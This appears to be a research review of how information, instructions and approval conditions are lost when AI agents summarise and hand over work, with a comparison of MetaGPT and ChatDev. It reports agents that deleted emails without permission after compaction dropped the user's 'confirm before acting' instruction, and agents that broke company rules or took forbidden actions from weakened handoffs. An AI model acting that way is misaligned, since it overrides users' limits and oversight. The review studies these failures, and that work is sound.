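Repeated retelling can remove disagreement from a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a text that set out three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data and acknowledged trade-offs between them. After 100 hops, the texts retained an average of 0.91 perspectives out of three, and only 59% still mentioned a trade-off. The models increasingly recast people's views as an impersonal framework of pillars, dimensions and principles. The keyword-based count of perspectives may treat some paraphrases as losses, but a judge model's ratings also showed a large shift towards frameworks.

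Suppose one reviewer thinks a release is safe and another objects because nobody has tested the login system. A retelling that lists "speed and security considerations" would contain nothing false, but the next agent would not learn that an objection is unresolved or whom to ask about it.

How much of a point survives retelling can also depend on what else is in the message. When models retold texts with four arguments about a housing or free-speech dispute, the arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their key terms, and the weaker ones kept 14%. The difference was much smaller when models retold each argument alone. For example, the environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its terms when retold alone and 14% when retold with the others. A minor but necessary requirement might lose detail in the same way in a brief full of more prominent ones, especially if agents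 have to pick out what is important.

Emotion also faded, most of all in intense texts. An ecstatic post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. The type of emotion sometimes lasted better. A judge model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious after 100 hops. After a single instruction to share the message with a human reader, that share fell to 27%, and most of the posts sounded hopeful. Emotion seldom matters between agents, but a worried report about a failing project might need to still sound worried when it reaches a human supervisor.

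Retelling can make a text more convincing. People rated the credibility of the most cautious kind of sweetener text at 3.78 out of 7 originally and 4.42 after the chain of retellings. The bold kind rose from 3.42 to 4.31. A convincing message is therefore poor evidence that earlier agents passed everything on.

### From news stories to task briefs

These studies identify changes to look for in a brief, but their rates of loss probably do not apply to briefs. A news reader can manage without the number of new jobs, but an agent that has to change a port needs the port number, and a model may well treat the two details differently. The amount lost also depends heavily on the instruction and the model. Zeng found that a strong model told to restate a whole brief could relay it almost without loss. Each chain also began with a finished text, so the models did not have to pass on what agents had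 learned along the way.

All three studies passed free-form text throughout, so they cannot show whether a schema would have protected it. In one study, the text about personal data began without lists, but models added them unprompted, and after 100 hops the versions contained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists. Most of the perspectives disappeared over the same hops. The lists had no required fields, and an agent could add a list after the content was already gone. A schema used from the first message might preserve more, particularly if it has a field for objections and the name of whoever raised them.

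## How repeated summaries lose unfinished findings and binding conditions

Unlike the models in the retelling experiments, agents often have to hand over unfinished work, such as a half-diagnosed fault or a release that still needs approval. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how well short notes preserve findings that take several attempts to work out. Sun and colleagues measured whether an unmet requirement still stops the next agent. Both found large losses in models that did well with the full information.

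### Worlds with hidden rules

Liu built 56 small text games, or worlds, whose rules the agent has to discover. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the agent has set the dials to match two of the lamps and has made one further move first. The game ends if three moves pass without a correct completion, and four completions win it. The screen does not show these rules, and the agent does not know the goal. It sees lamps change and games end, and has to work out which of its actions caused these events.

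Each attempt is a life, which earns between 0 and 5 marks. Every life has a new layout but the same rules, so passing on a list of moves helps little. A solution from one layout worked on another at most 5% of the time. The rules, however, fit in a short note. Liu prepared one of at most 300 characters for each world, and with it the weakest of the six models, deepseek-v4.1-flash, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. An agent that fails with another agent's 300-character note therefore probably lacks the rules rather than the skill to apply them, and the writer had enough space to state them. Wording also matters, since several of the prepared notes stated every rule but did not work until Liu reworded them.

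Liu compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can see |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The prepared note with the rules | No further note |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the previous agent | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the previous agent | The previous note and the records of all lives so far |
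| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Its own full history, because one agent plays every life | No note |

Solo and Oracle are single lives. The other four are sequences of eight lives, and Liu averaged the scores of lives 5 to 8. The records contain every screen and action but not the agents' reasoning.

All six models did worse in the relay than with a full memory. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 1.96 marks with no information, 3.77 in the relay and 4.41 with its full history. The full history therefore added 2.45 marks, and the relay lost 0.64 of them, or 26%. The share lost ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score as a single agent had after four lives. The chains were still improving at the end, so the notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

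Liu's design follows an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The models' results may have differed from the people's because the layout changed each time, which kept the models from passing on a route.

### Writing each note from the last one

The relay differs from the full memory in three ways. A new agent plays each life, it has only 300 characters to work from, and the writer of those characters never saw most of the earlier lives. Because each condition changes one thing at a time, the total loss splits exactly into three parts:

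> Memory − Relay = (Memory − Record relay) + (Record relay − Compaction relay) + (Compaction relay − Relay)

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, and the second is the loss from compressing the full record once. The third is the loss from repeated compression, in which each agent writes its summary from the previous summary instead of the full record. Liu ran all four conditions with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

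| Marks lost through | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Repeated compression | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent caused little or no loss. With GPT-6 Astra, new agents that read the full record did better than the agent that had played all the lives, possibly because the record left out the first agent's mistaken reasoning. Repeated compression caused the largest part of the loss for the two stronger models. A note of the same length written from the full record recovered 82% of the total loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

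The 82% is a share of a total that was already smaller because the new agents played better. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of the loss from compression alone with GPT-6 Astra and 69% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Choosing the worlds with the largest measured loss may also exaggerate the effect, since some of those worlds probably had unlucky chains. But the result held up on a wider set. Access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost across all 56 worlds, and 0.45 of the 0.54 marks that GPT-6 Astra lost across 29 worlds.

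Liu argues that a note contains what its writer has concluded, but some rules can be inferred only from several lives. Suppose one life in the world of dials ends because the dials were wrong, and another because the agent pressed the second button too soon. Either ending alone has many possible explanations, some of which an agent with both records could rule out. But the first agent does not know that a lamp's brightness mattered, so it leaves the brightness out of its note, and the second agent has nothing to compare with its own life. Similarly, an engineer's agent could lose evidence of an intermittent fault by leaving out a slow response that looked harmless.

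The scores support this account. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in worlds that a single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in those it solved in three or four, and 1.01 in those that took it longer or that it never solved. In the easiest worlds, one agent could find the rule and simply state it.

Liu had a model compare each note with a list of the world's rules. If a rule was correct in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. If a rule was absent, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The model usually kept earlier conclusions but rarely reached new ones. In the 12 worlds where Liu graded both kinds of note, late relay notes contained correct versions of 24% of the rules, compared with 47% for notes from writers who had the full record.

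A better model does not remove the problem. The two strongest models lost little in the worlds where the weaker ones lost the most, but they lost a good deal in harder worlds that the weaker models could barely learn.

The drawback of keeping the record is that it grows with every life, and the writer has to read all of it each time. Liu recommends storing the record outside the agents' working context and showing it only to whoever writes the next summary. The data processing inequality suggests the same remedy.

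### Why a ledger did not help

A natural remedy is to structure the note so that it has a place for unfinished findings. Liu tried a ledger that listed what the agents had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote ledgers and several other kinds of note for the same ten worlds.

| Request to the writer | Limit in characters | Average marks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 300 | 1.65 |
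| Revise the previous note | 300 | 1.98 |
| Ledger | 300 | 1.57 |
| Plain note | 600 | 2.48 |
| Ledger | 600 | 1.95 |
| Plain note | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| Mark what is verified and record unexplained observations | 1,500 | 3.49 |
| Plain note, written from the full record | 300 | 3.47 |

The ledger was no better than a plain note at 300 characters and about half a mark worse at 600. The writer still has to suspect that an unexplained lamp matters before recording it, even though the ledger's section for open questions seems like the right place for it. The sections also take up some of the little space available. Liu tested ledgers only up to 600 characters, so a longer one might do better.

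Allowing longer notes helped a great deal. A plain note of 1,500 characters did slightly better than a 300-character note written from the full record, presumably because it had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

These are artificial worlds, and Liu does not claim that agents would lose as much in real software projects. A model graded the notes, but two models agreed on 91% of the judgements, and the main results come from game scores, which need no grader. Liu has not released the code.

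*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts from it. When the model repeatedly overwrote its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When the system kept the original pieces and looked up the relevant one for each question, recall was about 95%. The paper attributes the lower recall to loss that compounds over successive summaries. Recall was lowest when the model summarized most often, but about half of the facts were missing however often it summarized, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping the source than for a loss that grows with each summary.

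Rewritten notes can also be worse than no notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from the ARC-AGI reasoning test. The model solved all of them without notes from earlier tasks, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used notes it kept updating. One cause was that agents drew general lessons from experiences that shared no underlying structure.

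### Instructions that disappear from a summary

Even an agent working alone can lose information. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent then works from the summary as if somebody else had written it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked the AI assistant OpenClaw to work on her inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the assistant deleted hundreds of emails while she tried to stop it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the assistant lost her instruction when it compacted the conversation.

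Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this incident into an experiment. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

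The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions, or 37%, and in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. A summary like that may lead the agent to delete emails even after the user repeats the instruction.

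Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions of different kinds into long conversations and had various systems compact the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. In one set of tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell as the history grew towards 100,000. Stating an instruction more forcefully or repeating it helped, but not enough to make retention reliable.

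Many of the test conversations were separate sessions joined together, so an instruction from the first might reasonably have looked irrelevant by the end. The average could therefore make the systems look worse than they are. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 requirements that people had written in real software issues, each paired with the record of an agent working on that issue. No system kept more than 28.6% of these requirements.

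Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with company rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the organisation. Seven models never broke the rules while the rules were in view, but did break them in 30% of runs after one compaction. Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the summary kept it. Models were much less likely to break rules they already tend to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, than rules particular to one company, such as a spending limit.

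Chen also had models work from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from just 15 runs, but the differences are large. The results fit the finding by He and colleagues that improving the writer of a summary helps more than improving its reader.

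Keeping instructions out of the summary worked well in both studies. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and attach the list to the summary. The lists retained between 90% and 95% of the instructions. In ordinary chat, the separate list kept 90%, while asking the summarising model to look out for instructions kept fewer than 40%. In Chen's tests, adding the original rule back after every compaction eliminated violations. The added text took up about 47 tokens.

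The separate list is a simple structured document, but it probably works more because the small model reads the user's own words and nobody rewrites the entries at the next compaction than because it has fields. Liu's notes, which had no fields, improved for a similar reason when their writers could go back to the record.

### Conditions that no longer bind

Copying an instruction protects it only if the copy keeps its force. Sun and colleagues describe a binding condition with four fields, which can be filled in for the invented brief about moving a service to a new port:

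| Field | Entry for the brief |
|---|---|
| Stop status | The release must not go ahead yet |
| Prerequisite | Security's approval, which is missing |
| Owner | The security team |
| Fallback | Ask security for approval and wait |

A message such as "Security approval is still outstanding, but the deadline is Friday" may be accurate, but it mentions the approval and omits the ban on releasing without it.

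Sun and colleagues' main experiments used invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. In each experiment, a reviewing agent read the full policy and identified the missing requirement. A second agent wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff and some notes about the task, without seeing the policy. The reviewer identified the missing requirement correctly in all 1,296 cases, so any later loss came from the handoff or from how the last agent used it.

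The handoffs were structured documents that included a recommended action and status fields as well as text. Sun and colleagues varied how the second agent wrote them, and checked whether the condition had weakened and whether the last agent tried a forbidden action. A condition counted as weakened if the handoff presented it as a mere caveat, left it for later, or lost information needed to act on it.

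| How the agent wrote the handoff | Conditions weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the condition on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept the schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

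Compression over several hops weakened the most conditions, but leaving the approval to the next agent, which Sun and colleagues call ownership deferral, led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. In one of their examples, the handoff treats an old memory note as apparent permission and tells the next agent to check the approval, without naming who has to give it. This may be more dangerous than a vague summary because it makes the approval look like a formality that somebody has already handled.

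These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. The experiment encouraged the second agent to defer the approval, put a deadline first or stress how low the risk was. The last agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit block but not for a caveat, so some forbidden actions followed directly from the experiment's rules. A more suspicious agent might have asked about the caveat.

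One model generated all the stages and the final document in a single response, so the hops were not separate handoffs either. The 97.2% therefore describes a model's simulation of a chain of summaries, and cannot establish how much each real hop would add. In a separate comparison, a light summary with one simulated hop weakened 25% of the conditions and led to no forbidden actions. With two hops, 100% of the conditions were weakened and the rate of forbidden actions was 54.2%, but the framing and the schema also differed between the procedures, so the increase may not come from the extra hop.

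The share of weakened conditions also varied widely by model, from 16.2% to 70.4% across all the ways of writing a handoff. An automatic check classified conditions as weakened or not, relying partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff. In a sample of handoffs, a panel of five other models agreed with the check on about 93% of them. Agreement was only 65% on whether the owner was still identifiable, so the results for that field are less certain.

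### Putting the force back

To see whether better handoffs would change the last agent's behaviour, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs in two ways, making 128 runs. The last agent recognised the condition as a reason to stop in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted all four fields from the original case, it recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

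They also tested the fields one at a time, using newly written handoffs for the same tasks.

| What the researchers restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |
| Owner | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

The prerequisite made surprisingly little difference. Every handoff in that row identified the missing approval, yet the last agent still tried to go ahead almost three-quarters of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a reader can have the right fact and still miss what follows from it. It is less surprising that the stop status worked, because the agent was instructed to stop for an explicit block. Restoring the fallback also replaced the recommended action, so its effect may come partly from the new recommendation.

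A designer can instead make the last agent more careful. With the handoffs unchanged, an instruction to check for visible authorisation reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction eliminated them. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a weakened condition. A test of only the final action would miss these weakened conditions, and another agent that later used the same handoff without such an instruction could take a forbidden action.

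### When the fields contain the wrong thing

Liu's ledger and Sun and colleagues' status fields show that a structured document can have the right fields and still fail, because the content of the fields matters more than their presence.

When agents kept the schema during compression, they weakened 27.8% of conditions, and no forbidden actions followed. With ordinary compression over several hops, they weakened 97.2%. The prerequisite was missing or weaker in 5.6% of handoffs that kept the schema, compared with 73.6% after ordinary compression. Fields with a specific purpose, such as stating whether work must stop, seem to help if the writer fills them from the original condition. These results come from 72 cases for each kind of compression, all with the simulated hops described above.

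A required field can also lead a writer to invent something. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied the summaries that OpenClaw writes when it compacts a conversation. The summaries have fixed sections for exact identifiers, rules, decisions, unfinished tasks and user requests. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office applications, and had another model check 26,881 summary entries. An entry counted as supported if its content came from an application's output or from the previous summary.

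| Section of the summary | Entries without support |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Unfinished tasks | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

Although the figures in the last two rows are high, unsupported entries were correct about as often as supported ones, at 90.6% and 92.2%. An accurate restatement of the task could count as unsupported because the user's original instruction did not count as a source. The instruction was excluded because the agent could still read it after compaction.

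The damage came from restatements that changed the meaning slightly. In one task, the user wanted yesterday's habit log copied for today, except that they had not meditated. The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". But the summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line. In another task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to an instruction to send the list, so the agent sent every title in the note, including ones the friend had not asked for.

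Min and Chen traced the cause of 35 failed runs. In 29, the agent caused the failure by acting on a particular entry in the summary, and in 15 that entry had changed the meaning of a requirement. These counts do not prove that the summary caused every failure, because models did the tracing and an agent that works from a summary will often act on its entries in successful runs too. But on a separate set of AppWorld tasks, deleting unsupported entries raised the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%, which suggests that at least some of those entries were harmful. The share was 78.6% when the model kept its full history.

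In one task, the filter wrongly removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna inferred the restriction again from the user's instruction, which was still in context. MiniMax-M3 did not, and failed in two of its three attempts. In a relay chain, neither model would have had the user's instruction.

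## How MetaGPT replaces dialogue with documents and diagrams

Hong and colleagues took the idea for MetaGPT's documents from human software companies. Many companies follow standard operating procedures, written routines that specify who does each step of a job, in what order, and what each step must produce. For example, a product manager uses a standard layout to describe what customers need, and the architect starts from that document. Hong and colleagues wrote such a procedure into the prompts of five agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. Each agent has a goal, constraints and a fixed output format. Some also have tools, such as web search for the product manager.

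### From a request to a program

One of the 70 tasks in Hong and colleagues' test set is to write a program that manages customer records. The program has to store each customer's name, birthday, age, sex and phone number in a file named client.db, and create the customer table if it does not exist yet. Users can add and change customers, and look them up or delete them by name. The program must also be concise and use no outside software beyond two named packages. The documents in this walk-through are invented, but they have the same parts as MetaGPT's.

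The product manager turns the request into a requirements document containing goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of features to build. A user story describes what a user wants to do and why, such as "As a shop assistant, I want to find a customer by name so that I can correct a phone number." The request doesn't specify what should happen if two customers are both named Ana Ruiz, and deleting by name, taken literally, would remove both. The product manager can resolve this with an entry such as "If several customers share a name, list them all and delete only the one the user picks."

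The architect then writes a design with a list of files, the data structures, the interface definitions and a sequence diagram. The data structures fix what a customer record consists of, including the type of each value, so that one file does not store birthdays as text while another expects dates. An interface definition gives the name of a function, what it takes and what it returns:

```
find_by_name(name: str) -> list[Customer]
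delete(customer_id: int) -> None
```

Here `str` means text, `int` means a whole number, and `None` means the function returns nothing. If the architect had written only that "the store module handles searching and deleting", the engineer might have written a delete function that expects a number and a web page that sends it a name. Each file would look reasonable by itself, but the program would fail the first time somebody tried to delete a customer.

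A sequence diagram shows which part of a program calls which, and in what order. In a drawing, each part has a vertical line, each call is an arrow from one line to another, and time runs down the page. A model can write the diagram as text, and other software can turn the text into a drawing. In PlantUML, a common notation for this, deleting a customer might look like this:

```
Page -> Store : find_by_name("Ana Ruiz")
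Store -> Page : customers 4 and 17
Page -> Store : delete(17)
Store -> Page : done
```

These lines specify that the program searches before it deletes, that the page has to narrow two customers down to one, and that the store deletes by number. The sentence "Users can delete a customer by name" would leave out all three details. The diagram can't show the ban on extra packages or the reason for deleting in two steps. It also doesn't show what happens when the search finds nobody, unless the architect draws that case.

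The project manager divides the design into tasks, roughly one per file, and the engineer writes the files. In this example, the task list might put the store before the page, because the page depends on the store. The tester then writes tests, such as one that adds two customers named Ana Ruiz, deletes one and checks that the other remains.

For the real version of this task, MetaGPT wrote 261 lines of documents and 73 lines of code, and the program worked flawlessly without human corrections. Across all 70 tasks, MetaGPT averaged 240 lines of documents and 192 lines of code per task.

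### Reading from a shared pool

MetaGPT's agents publish these documents in a shared message pool, which other agents read from, rather than sending them directly to one another. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, and starts work only when all of them have arrived. The architect, for instance, subscribes to the requirements document but has little use for the tester's output. Hong and colleagues say they chose this design so that an agent can get what it needs without asking another agent and waiting for the answer, and without searching through everything the team has written.

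The pool can also shorten the relay chain. If each agent saw only the previous document, the requirements would pass through the design and the task list, reaching the engineer after three handoffs. An engineer who reads the requirements document directly gets them after one. If each handoff preserved a given fact 90% of the time, the fact would reach the engineer 73% of the time after three handoffs and 90% of the time after one. When code fails, MetaGPT's engineer can go back to the requirements document and the design and compare the code with them.

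This benefit depends on which documents each agent subscribes to. An engineer that subscribes only to the task list is still three handoffs from the source. The format of the documents does not matter here, because a pool of ordinary memos would shorten the chain just as much. So would giving an agent a file's location instead of a summary, as some current products do.

Direct access also cannot correct the requirements document, which is already a retelling of the user's request. Some requests are as short as "Create a snake game", so most of the document's contents must come from the product manager. Hong and colleagues lengthened the requests for five tasks from an average of 13 words to 42. The programs' scores rose from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 4, but the programs needed slightly more corrections. The model's training data presumably covered such programs well enough to fill the gaps in the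 short requests, but it would not cover a company's own rules.

### A complete document for the wrong program

Hong and colleagues print the documents from a sample project whose user asks for an app "such that you can draw an image with it". The requirements document instead describes a colour meter under the heading "Original Requirements", meaning a tool that displays the colour under the mouse pointer as three numbers. The goals, user stories and list of five competing products are all about colour meters. The design is also for a colour meter, and the architect's entry in its section for anything unclear is "The requirement is clear to me."

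The final screenshot shows a drawing app, so the example probably mixes documents from two projects and is not evidence that MetaGPT misread the request. It still shows how hard such an error would be to catch. Every section has content, and the requirements and the design agree with each other. The two printed tests check that a colour picker starts at black and returns whatever colour the test has set, which could be true of either program. The chart of competing products is also valid, although its title is "Reach and engagement of campaigns". To find the mistake, an agent would have to compare the documents with the user's original request.

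### The case for documents and the case for dialogue

Hong and colleagues worry about idle talk as well as the telephone game. They imagine a product manager and an architect who greet each other and discuss lunch, and argue that such chatter makes agents more likely to invent things. A required format leaves little room for it. They also argue that models do better with narrow questions, such as which packages to use, than with a request for a whole program. This advantage comes from designing the program before coding it, so documents might improve the program even if a conversation would have lost no information.

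Qian and colleagues, who built ChatDev, attribute many coding errors to vague instructions, which a conversation can make more precise. Each subtask in ChatDev has an instructor and an assistant. The assistant can ask for missing details, which is called communicative dehallucination. The pair deals with one issue at a time and stops when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Missing modules were the most common error when ChatDev's tester ran the programs, at 46% of the total, so it helps if a programmer can ask exactly which package the code needs.

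To measure the effect of asking, Qian and colleagues removed this step. They scored quality as the product of the share of programs with no unfinished placeholders, the share that ran, and the similarity between the code and the request. Without the questions, quality fell from 0.395 to 0.309, mostly because the share of programs without placeholders fell from 56% to 47%. Removing the descriptions of the agents' roles lowered quality more, to 0.221, and reduced the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%.

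MetaGPT and ChatDev are more alike than the contrast between documents and dialogue suggests, since ChatDev's agents converse only within a phase. MetaGPT fixes the layout of what agents pass to each other and leaves out the questions they would ask in a dialogue. A more basic disagreement is over whether agents should add features that nobody requested. ChatDev's agents often do, adding a graphical interface or a harder level to a game, for example, and Qian and colleagues count this as a benefit. Someone who wants the program to match the requirements could consider the same features irrelevant.

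### MetaGPT against ChatDev

Hong and colleagues compared the two systems on seven of their 70 tasks: five games, a spreadsheet viewer and the customer-records program. They rated each program from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless) and counted how many times a person had to correct the code. A correction typically changed up to three lines.

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT without execution feedback | Full MetaGPT |
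|---|---|---|---|
| Executability, out of 4 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |

With execution feedback, the engineer writes tests, runs the code and fixes what fails, retrying up to three times. This feedback accounts for most of the fall in human corrections. The full system needed 1.67 fewer corrections than ChatDev, but only 0.25 fewer without execution feedback. One would expect this from the data processing inequality, because running a program produces evidence that none of the documents contained.

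The executability scores are more favourable to the documents, since MetaGPT reached 3.67 without execution feedback. Without this feedback, it also needed only about 1.2 corrections per 100 lines of code, compared with about 3.2 for ChatDev. But MetaGPT's programs were much longer, and a longer program is not necessarily better, especially when the request asks for a concise one. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' measure of productivity, which is the number of tokens used per line of code. MetaGPT used half as many tokens per line as ChatDev, but 62% more in total.

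The exact scores are uncertain. In another table, Hong and colleagues report ratings for the same seven tasks that average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev. The main comparison's averages of 3.75 and 2.25 must come from a different set of ratings, since seven whole-number ratings cannot produce either figure. The seven tasks may also have been easier than most, because MetaGPT without execution feedback averaged 3.36 across all 70 tasks.

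Qian and colleagues found the opposite. They used GPT-3.5 and tasks from their own set of 1,200 software requests. ChatDev's programs ran 88% of the time and MetaGPT's 41%. When people compared pairs of programs from the two systems, they preferred ChatDev's in 88% of cases and MetaGPT's in 8%. The weaker model may explain part of the reversal. On five of Hong and colleagues' tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Since the two teams used different tasks and different definitions of a working program, and each found its own system better, it is unclear from their results whether documents work better than dialogue.

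*UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) gives the same scores for MetaGPT and ChatDev as Qian and colleagues did, so its comparison is not independent confirmation. The paper's change to ChatDev targets wrong early decisions that later agents accept. If the probabilities a model assigned to its words suggest it was unsure, the system searches the web before continuing. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, this raised quality from 0.578 to 0.649.

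### What the ablations removed

Hong and colleagues ran an ablation on MetaGPT, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They tested different combinations of roles on two tasks.

| Agents | Executability, out of 4 | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 |
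| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Adding the architect to a team that already had the other three agents doubled the score. But the architect supplies the design itself as well as the interface definitions and the diagram, so the gain can't be credited to the format alone. Testing the format would require keeping the architect and having it write the same design in ordinary prose. Testing documents against dialogue would also require comparing a version in which the engineer can question the architect with one in which it can't. Hong and colleagues ran neither test. Zeng's later experiments come much closer to testing the telephone-game argument because they change the format while keeping the original facts the same.

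Results on short coding exercises also call for caution. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9%, which Hong and colleagues compare with a published score of 67% for GPT-4 alone. Execution feedback contributed 4.2 percentage points to MetaGPT's score, leaving 81.7% without it. When they ran GPT-4 alone and used a program to extract the code from its replies, it averaged 81.2%. The roles and documents therefore seem to have added very little. However, the comparison may involve different versions of GPT-4, and the architect role has little to design when a problem needs only one function.

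Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on how well programs ran, what they cost and how many corrections they needed. They did not measure how often agents invented something or isolate the effect of the schemas. Later accounts can overstate this evidence. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) reports that MetaGPT "substantially reduces hallucination and incoherence" compared with teams without such constraints.

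### Later tests of MetaGPT

In *MegaAgent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked several systems running on GPT-4o or GPT-4 to write a game of Gobang, in which players try to place five pieces in a row. MetaGPT never produced a working computer opponent, and in one case it wrote tic-tac-toe instead. Wang and colleagues blame a procedure that was too simple, too little communication between the agents and a lack of debugging tools. When they asked MetaGPT for a set of national policies, it produced a Python program, presumably because all its roles were for making software. In their own system, MegaAgent, the agents write a procedure for each task instead of following a predefined one.

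Tests in 2026 used stronger models and larger tasks. In *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026) had MetaGPT and three widely used coding tools rebuild parts of six real websites with Gemini 3 Pro. Each site's requirements contained between 50 and 200 scenarios. MetaGPT passed 76.7% of the tests for a wiki but only 18.8% for a travel site. It did better than all three coding tools on two of the six sites, and used far fewer tokens than any of them. On 101 small Android apps it did worst, and only 23% of its apps compiled.

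Kong and colleagues argue that when MetaGPT's product manager misreads a requirement, nothing stops the mistake from passing into the design and the code, and the resulting program is "structurally sound but functionally broken". The test scores do not show how many failures began this way, but results from their own system, ARC, support the general point. ARC also starts from requirements in a fixed format, but it writes tests for each part of the design before it writes the code. It passed an average of 85% of the tests for the six websites. When it did not write its own tests, it passed 55%, with requirements in the same format.

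The content of the requirements mattered too. When Kong and colleagues added missing scenarios and constraints to the Android documents, again without changing the format, the share of tests that ARC passed rose from 42% to 68%. A missing constraint also caused one of ARC's failures on the websites. The requirements for a railway booking site did not say that two users cannot register the same ID, so ARC did not enforce the rule.

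MetaGPT averaged 33.9% accuracy in a test by Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), while a team of five agents with equal roles that broadcast free-form messages to one another averaged 73.9%. The test, reported in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran MetaGPT's original 2023 code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The tasks were to analyse a dataset, repair a library with eight planted bugs and extend another library.

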